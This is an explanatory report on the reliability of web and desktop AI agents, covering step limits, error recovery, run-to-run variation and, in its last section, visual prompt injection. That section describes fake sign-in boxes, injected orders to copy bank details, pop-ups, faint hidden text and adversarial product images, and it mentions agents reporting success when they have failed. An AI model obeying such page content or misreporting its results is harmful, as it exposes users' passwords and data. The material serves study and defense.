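The step limit accounted for a large part of the failures on the live-web tasks of *Odysseys*. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the 200 tasks perfectly when Jang and colleagues limited it to 100 steps, 59.5% with 150, 67.0% with 180 and 76.5% with 200. It made about as much progress per step with the higher limits. (The paper gives the counts at 100 and 200 steps as 86 and 153, but 44.5% of 200 is 89, which is also the total of its results by difficulty. The gain was therefore 64 tasks.)

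Fitting the formula to benchmark scores can produce meaningless numbers. For example, a success rate of 44.5% over an average of 81 steps would imply an accuracy of about 99% per step, but the harness had stopped many of the runs while the agent was still making progress.

Even with the limit raised to 200 steps, 47 tasks failed, and the harness cut off 14.5% of all runs. Jang and colleagues calculate that the score would have been 86% if every run that hit the limit had eventually succeeded. At least 28 of the 47 failures therefore had a cause other than the step limit. In one, the agent opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials, then abandoned them to write a script to fetch the data, and never filled in the document the user had asked for.

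Even a run that reaches the limit may not have needed more steps. When planning a birthday weekend in New York, Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and used up all 200 without opening the pages for individual baseball games or writing the summary. The agent that kept returning to Video Games also ran out of steps, but only because it was stuck in a loop. The clearest way to tell whether more steps would help is to raise the limit. This did not help Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, which had completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200. On the same tasks, Opus 4.6 went from about 10% to 64.5%.

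A higher step limit takes more time and money. Jang and colleagues put a 100-step run of Opus 4.6 at about 30 minutes and $2.50. Newer models do better on the same benchmark. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.1% for GPT-5.5 and 81.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, averaged over three runs. The paper's harness also let the agents use a command line, which may account for part of the improvement.

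### How often agents recover

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that agents undo 80% of their errors. Hu and colleagues measured recovery directly on desktop tasks that often involve several applications. They collected 619 failed runs by six models, and annotators identified the step where each run went wrong. They then restored the computer to its state at that step, or 5 to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. The model received its own history, including the mistake, but no hint that anything was wrong.

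GPT-5.5 went on to complete the task from 21.7% of these starting points, Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%, and Kimi-K3, a large open model, from 12.0%. Three smaller open models recovered less than 5% of the time. The chance declined as the error receded into the past:

| Steps since the error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 29.4% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 25.8% | 12.8% |
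| 10 | 21.4% | 21.7% | 10.3% |
| 15 | 14.3% | 18.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0% | 18.2% | 6.3% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harness showed the model only the 20 most recent screenshots, and Hu and colleagues attribute much of the fall in recovery to zero at 25 steps to the loss of the screenshot that revealed the error. This explanation is plausible, but the samples for the strong models are tiny. For Opus 4.8, the published percentages and totals work out to recovery from 2 of 11 starting points at 20 steps and 0 of 7 at 25, a difference that chance could easily produce.

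A recovery rate of 22–24% is also not the r in the formula, because the experiment included only errors that had already ruined a run. It left out any mistake that the agent had noticed and fixed the first time. If an agent makes 100 errors and fixes 80 of them as it goes, only the other 20 can end up in such an experiment. If it then recovers from a fifth of those on a second try, its r is 80%, but the experiment would measure a recovery rate of 20%, close to the reported 22–24%. If r were 22%, the 50-step example would have a success rate of 46% instead of 82%.

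Recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. Among the runs that restarted right after the mistake, 33 of the 48 recoveries were from slips such as a missed click or a typing error, which show on the screen at once, and none were from planning errors. Planning errors were also harder to spot, because a flawed plan can produce a series of screens that all look normal.

Recovery is much more common when the failure is visible. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) describes TESSARA, a tool that writes test scripts for websites and steps back when an action fails. It backtracked 1,118 times and was able to continue in 857 of those cases (76.7%). This figure counts only failures that the tool had already detected, and being able to continue is easier than completing the task correctly. An agent may well undo most of its missed clicks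 but notice almost none of its wrong assumptions, and a single value for r would then hide the errors that do the most damage.

Hu and colleagues gave models hints about their errors to find out what prevents recovery. Telling GPT-5.5 that it had made an error somewhere raised its recovery rate from 21.7% to 27.5%. Telling it the step, application and type of error raised the rate to 42.0%. Opus 4.8 improved by similar amounts. Locating the error was therefore a bigger obstacle than recognizing that one had occurred, but both models still failed to recover more than half the time even with the detailed hint.

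When the error was in an application no longer on screen, agents without hints went back to it in only 33% of runs. In the rest, they edited later results, such as correcting a post but leaving the wrong figures in its source file. Agents never recovered without going back. When told where the error was, they went back in 93% of runs, but repaired the damage and finished in only about one in ten of those runs.

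### What the remedies achieve

Training agents to recover from errors has the clearest measured benefit. Hu and colleagues generated 8,577 examples in which an agent repairs an earlier error and used them to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model. Its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%, and its success rate on ordinary runs of the same benchmark rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised success on ordinary runs to only 13.8% and left the recovery rate at 0.35%. Recovery training also raised the success rate on *Odysseys* from 24.1% to 34.9%. However, even the recovery-trained model never recovered from errors made 20 or more steps earlier.

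Dividing a task into subtasks helps only if each part is checked before the next one starts. Without those checks, the agent still has to get all the same steps right. If the 50-step task with a 2% error rate and no recovery is divided into five parts of ten steps, each part succeeds 82% of the time. If a perfect check follows each part and the agent can redo a failed part once from a clean start, overall success rises from 36% to 84%, with at most 18% more steps on average. Retrying the entire task once would raise success to only 60% and add 64% more steps on average. If the check catches only half of the failed parts, success with the five-part approach falls to 56%. Real checks can be even worse. The completion check described in the previous section prevented only a small share of false completions.

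Checks after single actions are easier to build. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) marks each action as a success or failure, so errors show up at the step where they happen. Like the before-and-after checks described earlier, this works better for missed clicks than for wrong dates.

Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint. On a website, pressing the back button may not be enough, because forms lose their contents and pages change. *WebOperator* (2025) handles this by opening the nearest saved address in a second tab, repeating the scrolling and form entries that followed, and comparing the result with a saved snapshot. If they don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged. The method fails after a destructive action such as deleting a record, because the site is no longer in the saved state.

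Rolling back a page requires rolling back the agent's history too. Otherwise the agent may treat a form as filled in when it is now empty. But if the rollback erases all record of the failed attempt, the agent may make the same choice again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the history and the environment together and keeps a separate memory of what went wrong. *DART* (2026), designed for agents that call structured tools, tries to preserve later work the agent has already committed, and it repeated less work than a full rerun.

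Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to a checkpoint just before the error would have been enough to recover from it in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, so the agent would have repeated the mistake after returning to the checkpoint. The estimate comes from Claude's reading of the runs, and nobody reran them with a checkpoint in place.

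Re-planning often failed for a similar reason. In 34 of the 95 runs, the agent responded to a problem, usually by re-planning or retrying, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, and the agent ended up in the same loop. The study looked only at failed runs, so it would have missed cases where re-planning worked. Still, the results suggest that a new plan should begin by checking the assumptions behind the old one. For the hotel agent, that would mean reopening the calendar before looking for another room.

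None of these methods can reliably undo what has happened outside the browser. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Rolling back can even make things worse, because an agent that returns to a point before a payment may pay again. Ordinary software often prevents this by attaching the same identifying key to a repeated request, so the recipient can ignore the duplicate. But an agent writes its request anew each time, and a key computed from the second version may not match the first key. A check is therefore most valuable just before an irreversible action. For the hotel agent, that means checking the booking summary, which shows the wrong date no matter how many steps earlier the error occurred.

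## Why the same task succeeds on one run and fails on the next

The hotel agent may catch its wrong check-in date on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, even with the same request, model and website. An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. An agent that scores 50% might complete the same half of its tasks every time, or it might have an even chance of completing each one. In the first case, a user can learn which tasks not to give the agent, but in the second, the user has to check every result.

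### Counting successes over repeated runs

Two measures distinguish these cases: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the average success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

To estimate them, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then consider every possible group of k runs and work out what share of the groups contains at least one success, or nothing but successes. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the formulas given by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, are

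pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here is an invented example with four tasks and four runs of each.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a museum's opening hours | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | 100% |
| Renew a library loan | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | 50% |
| Book a refundable room | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% | 0% |
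| Set a slider to an exact value | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | | | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The four runs of the library loan task form six pairs, and both runs succeed in three of them, so the task's pass^2 is 50%. Across all tasks, the agent succeeds on half of its runs. It completes 75% of the tasks at least once in four runs (pass@4), but only 25% in all four (pass^4).

A high pass@k is useful to someone who can recognize a good result and retry without consequences, such as a user looking for a half-remembered article. It also helps an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who gives an agent the same chore every week and doesn't check the outcome needs a high pass^k.

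Both estimates assume that runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, notes that pass^k predicts the results of new runs only if these assumptions hold. Conditions differ if a live website changes between runs, and runs are not independent if the agent remembers its last attempt.

### Reliable and unreliable tasks

In an April 2026 study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that GPT-5, running in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks in the desktop benchmark OSWorld at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks on some runs and failed them on others. This gap suggests how large the problem can be, but it is not an estimate for current browser agents, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and OSWorld consists mainly of tasks in office programs,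 system settings and other desktop software, with some browser tasks.

The unreliability is concentrated in some of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of its OSWorld runs. If it had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all three runs for 35% of tasks (0.702³), but it did so for 61%. It would also succeed on some runs and fail on others for 63% of tasks, whereas the published averages imply between 14% and 27%.

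When tasks differ in difficulty, an agent's average chance of succeeding several times in a row is always higher than it would be if every task had the same average success rate. If an agent succeeds 100% of the time on one task and 40% of the time on another, its average is 70%. Its chance of three successes in a row is 100% on the first task and 6.4% on the second, which averages 53%. With two 70% tasks, that average would be 34%.

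Tests outside the browser have found a similar split between tasks an agent always passes, tasks it never passes, and tasks with mixed results. In *Bank-World*, a Claude Opus model attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. It passed six every time, never passed eight, and had mixed results on the other 11. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 scenarios in all five runs and failed one in all five. The other 16 accounted for most of the variation in its score.

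For browsers, the clearest evidence comes from short tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on individual page controls, such as a date picker or a filterable table. The researchers ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks, both as screenshot-only and as hybrid agents. The screenshot-only GPT-5 mini agent scored 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different outcome on the second run, with 24 changing from failure to success and 24 from success to failure. If the agent had had the same 52.5% chance of success on every task, about half of the outcomes would have changed.

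| Model | Hybrid: success rate | Hybrid: outcomes that changed | Screenshot-only: success rate | Screenshot-only: outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 2.5% | 87.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1% | 5.8% | 77.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.7% | 7.9% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.4% | 9.0% | 80.6% | 12.2% |

Every model was more consistent as a hybrid agent, partly because hybrid agents succeeded more often, and an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much between runs. Two hybrid agents were still more consistent than the screenshot-only Gemini 3 Flash when all three succeeded about 87% of the time, with 5.8% and 7.9% of their outcomes changing, compared with 9.4%. The difference is only four to ten tasks, so it is weak evidence that the design itself matters. An effect is plausible, though, because a click by coordinates may land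 on one run and narrowly miss on the next. The changed outcomes came mostly from medium and hard tasks and from controls that need dragging, such as sliders.

### Randomness in the model

The most obvious source of variation is random sampling, which is deliberate. For each token it outputs, a language model calculates the probability of every possible token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the hotel agent has a 55% chance of ticking the "free cancellation" filter and a 45% chance of sorting by price, it will sort by price on almost half of its runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

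Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared two temperature-0 runs of the same model on 980 programming tasks. Of these, 113 (11.5%) passed on one run and failed on the other. Bjarnason and colleagues also found differences between temperature-0 runs in their study of 60,000 coding-agent runs, about half of which used that setting.

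The remaining differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230. Adding another 4 has the same result. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

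The order of addition changes because companies process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this is the main reason that nearly all commercial model services give varying answers at temperature 0. When a batch is small, the software may split each sum among more processor cores to keep them busy, which changes the order. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a user can't control how many other people are using the service. Software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size solves the problem, but it can be slower. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

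Most rounding differences have no visible effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them at the level of single tokens and found that they matter when a token's probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8, where no token is close to certain, and barely matter when it is close to 0 or 1.

An agent makes so many choices that some will be nearly tied, and each choice affects the ones after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. One model's runs diverged at a median of the 5th token at its normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so removing the sampling only delayed the divergence. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check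 the Django source code". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded. The different wording may not have caused the outcome by itself, since the runs could have diverged again later.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing this randomness makes agents reliable. They ran three small open models on OSWorld at temperature 0, with software that keeps the arithmetic the same for any batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

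At temperature 0, an agent always takes the most likely token, which makes it consistent but can also make it repeat the same mistakes. One of the coding agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while a larger model scored about the same at both. Users often can't choose temperature 0. OpenAI's service, for example, required a temperature of 1 for GPT-5.

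UI-TARS's results varied between runs even without randomness in the model. It solved 29.0% of tasks on an average run, but only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. If the software worked as intended, the differences must have come from outside the model.

### Changes on the page

Loading times can make runs differ even if the website's content stays the same. The hotel agent may see an empty results page on one run, because the harness took its screenshot too early, and a list of rooms on the next. Waiting until the page stops changing is safer, but a page with a rotating advertisement may never stop changing.

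On live websites, prices and availability change too, and a site may block an agent on one visit and admit it on the next. *BrowserForge* (2026) found that agents met an access barrier, such as a CAPTCHA, in 9% of the runs analyzed. An agent usually can't do much about a barrier, even when it recognizes one. The study doesn't report how often a repeat visit would have gotten through.

Changes unrelated to the task can also affect whether an agent succeeds. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered the cursor size, the icons, the position of the dock, the time zone and in one case the wallpaper of the OSWorld desktop. They compared three runs on the ordinary desktop with a mixed set of one ordinary run and two altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three ordinary runs, but only 55.7% in all three runs of the mixed set. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance,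 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, hardly changed (35.7% and 35.5%). The researchers call these changes purely cosmetic, although moving the dock shifts other things on the screen and a new time zone changes the clock. A redesigned website or a new banner would usually change far more.

### Ambiguous instructions

When a request has more than one reasonable meaning, an agent may choose a different one on each run. The Lisbon user asked for a "refundable" room. On one run, the agent might pick a room with free cancellation until the day before arrival, and on another, a cheaper room that is refundable only until the end of the week. Both rooms fit the instruction, but the user may accept only one.

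OSWorld has many tasks with ambiguous instructions. One task is to add a "note" to a slide, which could mean a comment or the speaker notes, but the test accepts only the speaker notes. Another is to make Times New Roman the default font, but it is unclear whether this means for one document or for all future ones.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to include whatever the test would check. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. The agent learned only that it had failed in one version, while in the other a simulated user told it what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs, counting successes after a retry.

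| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after "you failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude about as much as letting them retry up to five times without an explanation. This suggests that many of their failures came from not knowing what the test required. Kimi gained much more from retries, so its failures probably came more from execution.

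A real user would probably see smaller gains. The rewritten instructions drew on the code that grades each task, and some of them compensated for a faulty test instead of clarifying an unclear request. In one task, the user asks for five addresses, but the grading code accepts exactly three. The "clarified" version asks for three, and the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three. The simulated user also had access to the grading criteria. In a task about turning off a setting called "Dim screen when inactive", the agent turned off dimming, but the test checked a different setting. The simulated user told the agent that setting's exact name.

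For a user without an answer key, the practical equivalent is an agent that asks for missing details. The hotel agent could ask how late the user needs to be able to cancel, ideally before it compares 30 rooms. Knowing when to ask is hard, because an agent that asks about every detail saves the user little work.

### Different plans for the same task

Runs can also differ when the instruction is clear, because there are often several ways to do a task and some are more fragile than others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SaaS-Bench*, on long office tasks in 23 web applications for jobs such as accounting and human resources. Their hybrid agents worked only through the browser. Each task has a list of checkpoints, and the score is the weighted share that the agent passes. Here are three runs on each of two tasks.

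| Task | Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle an employee grievance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.4% | 67.9% | 0% |
| Process an expense claim | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Process an expense claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Process an expense claim | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On its best run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished the work in the personnel system, recorded two expenses and created three follow-up tasks. It failed to set up an event in a ticketing application but continued with the parts that didn't depend on it. On another run it stalled after the early personnel-system work, and on its worst run it passed no checkpoints.

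Shi and colleagues attribute these swings to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unhelpful approach may not have enough left to finish. This explanation fits the cases they describe, but they didn't test it by restarting agents from the same decision point. They also rule out the environment because they reset every application before each run. However, a reset restores the data but not the exact timing of each page, so timing may have contributed.

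None of these runs completed its task, so under strict scoring pass@3 and pass^3 are both zero and the agents look perfectly consistent. (The pass@3 that Shi and colleagues report is the average of the best partial scores, which was about 8 points above the single-run average.) Similarly, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, one agent failed all 18 tasks of a certain type on all three attempts, although its best and worst partial scores on a task differed by 0.202 on average. A small gap between pass@k and pass^k is a good sign only if both scores are high.

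If changing plans causes failures, keeping the agent to one plan might help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had their three small models write a plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, then follow it on every run at temperature 0. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% with ordinary runs to 18.8% with a fixed plan for OpenCUA, and from 15.2% to 16.9% for UI-TARS, but stayed about the same for Qwen (22.2% and 21.9%). A plan written before the agent has seen most of the screens can easily be bad, and every run then repeats its mistakes.

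Plans based on experience worked better for some models. All runs in this experiment used the clarified instructions. After three runs, a language model compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan and a list of things to do and avoid. The agent followed this advice for three more runs, and then the language model revised it.

| Tasks solved three times out of three | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
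|---|---|---|---|
| No plan from earlier runs | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved twice, Kimi improved once and then slipped slightly, and Claude got worse before recovering most of the loss. The researchers suspect Claude got worse because it tends to solve tasks with code, which can change files without any sign on the screen, and the plan was written from screenshots. The system also had reliable information about which earlier runs had succeeded. A user's agent would have to work that out itself, and agents often report success when they have failed. The method makes most sense for a chore that recurs on the same site, since a one-off booking has no earlier runs to learn from.

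### Choosing the best of several attempts

Another approach is to accept the variation and use it. The agent does the task several times, and a judge, usually another language model, picks the best attempt. This can help only with tasks that the agent sometimes gets right, so the success rate can't exceed pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in k attempts.

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran agents ten times on each OSWorld task and had a judge choose one of the runs. A model first describes each run from before-and-after screenshots, and the judge then compares all ten descriptions. This raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% for an average run to 69.9%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%.

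In the 2026 study, the same agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and 36% in all ten. The judge's choice of run therefore mattered for the roughly 42% of tasks that the agent solved on some runs but not others. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the judge picked a successful run for roughly 80% of those tasks, compared with about 63% for a random pick.

Extra runs can add almost nothing if the method of judging them is poor. With WebJudge, which scored each run from 1 to 5 without comparing it with the others, GPT-5 Mini reached only 50.4%, less than a percentage point above its average. Each run also took about 15 minutes and 35 model calls on average, so ten runs take about two and a half hours of agent time, although they can run in parallel.

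Selecting the best of several complete runs also assumes that the other runs have no lasting effects. This is true on OSWorld, where each run has its own virtual computer. On a real hotel site, ten runs could make ten bookings, and somebody would have to cancel nine of them. If each run also emailed the hotel about a late arrival, nobody could take those emails back. Running the attempts one after another and stopping at the first success avoids some duplicates, but a failed attempt may already have booked the wrong room.

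Choosing among several actions before each step avoids this problem. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have one model propose four or eight next actions and a second model select the one to carry out. They point out that someone running an agent on their own computer has nowhere to run ten complete attempts, because they have only one such computer. On command-line tasks, the method raised accuracy by 5–10% and made results more consistent across repeated runs. Agents also took fewer turns and got stuck in loops less often. Using only two proposals gave hardly any benefit.

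The selecting models were stronger than the proposing models. On their own, the selectors solve about 82% and 88% of the tasks and the proposers 47% and 73%, so some of the improvement may come from using a better model. The method also needs several proposals and a selection at every turn, and Bhandari and colleagues regard it as more of a thought experiment than a practical tool. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* argues that choosing one action at a time can keep an agent on a difficult route when a separate attempt would have found an easier one.

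The hotel booking can use both approaches together. Several copies of the agent search separately and stop at the booking summary. A judge compares the summaries with the user's request and picks one copy to press "Book". This would catch a wrong date as long as at least one copy got it right and the judge noticed the difference. It works only if every step before the last click is harmless. Some sites hold a room for each visitor who reaches the payment page, and copies that share an account may overwrite each other's choices. The price can also change while the judge is deciding, so the chosen copy has to read the summary again before it pays.

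## How page content can take control of an agent

The failures described so far, such as the hotel agent picking the wrong date or overlooking the taxes, can all happen on an honest website. In visual prompt injection, an attacker designs part of a page to make agents act on the attacker's behalf, and an agent comes across it during an ordinary task.

### From a web page to a harmed user

The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or to the running agent. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) divides such an attack into four stages. For the sign-in box on the Lisbon hotel page, the stages would be as follows.

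1. *Injection.* The attacker buys an advertising slot and fills it with the box.
2. *Perception.* The harness captures the box in its screenshot, along with the rest of the page.
3. *Interpretation.* The model treats signing in as a step toward booking the room.
4. *Execution.* The agent presses "Continue" and types the user's password into a page that the attacker runs.

The attack fails if any stage does, for example because the agent never scrolls down to the box or has no password to type.

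Many people can put content on a page. A site's operator controls all of it, including where each button leads. An advertiser supplies an image and a link, a hotel or seller supplies photos and a description, and a commenter supplies text and sometimes a picture. Anyone can email a user whose agent reads the inbox. Attackers can also exploit a security hole to display their own box over someone else's site. Even a trustworthy website can therefore expose a user to an attack.

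To find out who plants prompt injections in practice, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for typical phrases. They found 12,075 cases on 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, contributors such as sellers and job posters 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. Operators often repeat one text across many pages, so commenters make up a larger share when the cases are counted by host. They were responsible on 81 of the 285.

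Many of these texts pose little danger to users. About 7,000 of the cases in a larger set of 15,387 were attempts to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to identify bots. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed an ordinary-looking sign-in box or a message inside an image.

The effect on the agent depends on the content. An instruction can replace the user's goal, so the agent looks for a bank statement instead of a hotel. The sign-in box adds a false step toward the user's goal without changing the goal itself. An altered photo may change only which hotel the agent picks.

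The harm depends on what the agent can reach. Shapira and colleagues list nine kinds of harm. Four are possible with any agent: ending the task early, trapping the agent in a loop, sending it to another site, and making it report false information. The other five need more access. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser can use accounts that are already logged in, so it could read private messages, post in the user's name, reveal saved passwords or join a video call with the camera on. An agent that opens a fresh browser on the user's computer starts without those logins but may be able to open local files. An agent on a remote server can reach the least, unless the user has given it passwords. Attacks can also harm people other than the user, such as readers misled by a false post or an honest hotel owner who loses a booking because the agent's choice was manipulated.

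### Visible text that gives orders

The most direct method is to write an instruction on the page. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built around mock versions of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a chat app, with the instructions placed in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. One instruction is to find a file of bank details on the user's computer and copy the details into a form. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked for or which agent will read the text, and leaves it where agents are likely to find it.

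An injected instruction is more likely to work if it resembles the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user asked for a summary of them. Cao and colleagues explain that replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something fits the task. Part of the difference may also arise because an agent that is only summarizing has less reason to take any action.

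Attackers can create this resemblance themselves by disguising the instruction as help with the task. Shapira and colleagues do this with, for example, a notice that the page is out of date and a newer version is on another site. They find the disguise especially effective when the request is broad and the agent has to plan its own steps.

An early study shows how much knowing the user's task can help an attacker. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, showed pop-ups to agents built on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. That figure is dated, because much newer models have replaced all five. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the pop-up displayed a summary of the user's request. A real attacker would rarely know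 the request, so the researchers tried other texts as well. The table gives the share of steps in which the agent clicked, for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop tasks and GPT-4o on web tasks.

| Text in the pop-up | Screenshot-only, desktop | Hybrid, desktop | Hybrid, web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
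| No text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The empty box attracted hardly any clicks, so the text mattered far more than the interruption. In some successful attacks, the agent's written reasoning described the correct next step and never mentioned the pop-up, but the agent still clicked it. A defense that checks only the reasoning would miss these attacks. Clicks had no consequences in this study, so the results don't show how often an agent would have gone on to do harm.

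### Ordinary notices with a harmful button

A request to sign in doesn't look suspicious the way an order to copy bank details does, because legitimate sites show the same request every day. The attack behind the Lisbon sign-in box relies on this.

Zhang and colleagues wrote six such notices, two each about proving that the visitor is human, signing in, and granting a permission. They made three versions of each notice, in which the button immediately downloads a file, opens a fake sign-in page, or opens a page that asks for access. The visible text is the same in all three versions, so a defense that looks only at a screenshot of the notice can't distinguish between them. The attacker needs a way to display the notice, such as an advertising slot, and usually a web page for the button to open.

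The researchers tested the notices on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, without any defense. It completed the attacker's action in 92.0% of 540 runs as a screenshot-only agent and in 89.3% as a hybrid agent. The researchers counted a sign-in case as complete as soon as the agent typed anything into the attacker's form, so these figures don't measure how often it would give away a real password.

### Text that people can barely see

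An attacker can also hide instructions from people in text that a model can still read. A screenshot stores each pixel's brightness as a number, typically from 0 to 255. Black text at 3% opacity on a white background has a value of about 247, while the background is 255. A person would normally see a blank area, but the model receives the numbers and can detect the difference.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) describes an attack on phone agents that uses a nearly transparent layer over the screen. It puts the limit of human perception at about 5% opacity under normal viewing conditions. On a website, the faint text could be part of the page or of an uploaded image. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the Comet browser read such text. Zhang and colleagues mention a related attack in which the text appears only when a model service shrinks the image.

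Making text faint mainly hides it from the person supervising the agent, and doesn't make the model any more likely to obey it. A user watching the agent work might notice a pop-up demanding bank details, but would have little chance of noticing faint text.

### Images that change the agent's choice

An altered image can influence an agent even if it contains no words. A model computes its answer from pixel values, so someone with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to those values will make a chosen answer more likely. Researchers have studied such images, called adversarial examples, for more than a decade. Two 2026 studies use them against browser agents.

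*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called WebMirage. Suppose a seller wants agents to choose her carpet over the others on a results page. She controls only the product photo, and can't add instructions or see the user's exact request. But before uploading it, she needs full access to the model and the agent's code, which is realistic only if both are public, as they were in the study.

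The results page also changes between visits. The carpet may be third in the list one day and seventh the next, beside different competing products and with a different element number. Han and colleagues therefore prepared each image using many rearranged versions of the page. They limited the change in each pixel value to 16 out of 255, or about 6% of the full range.

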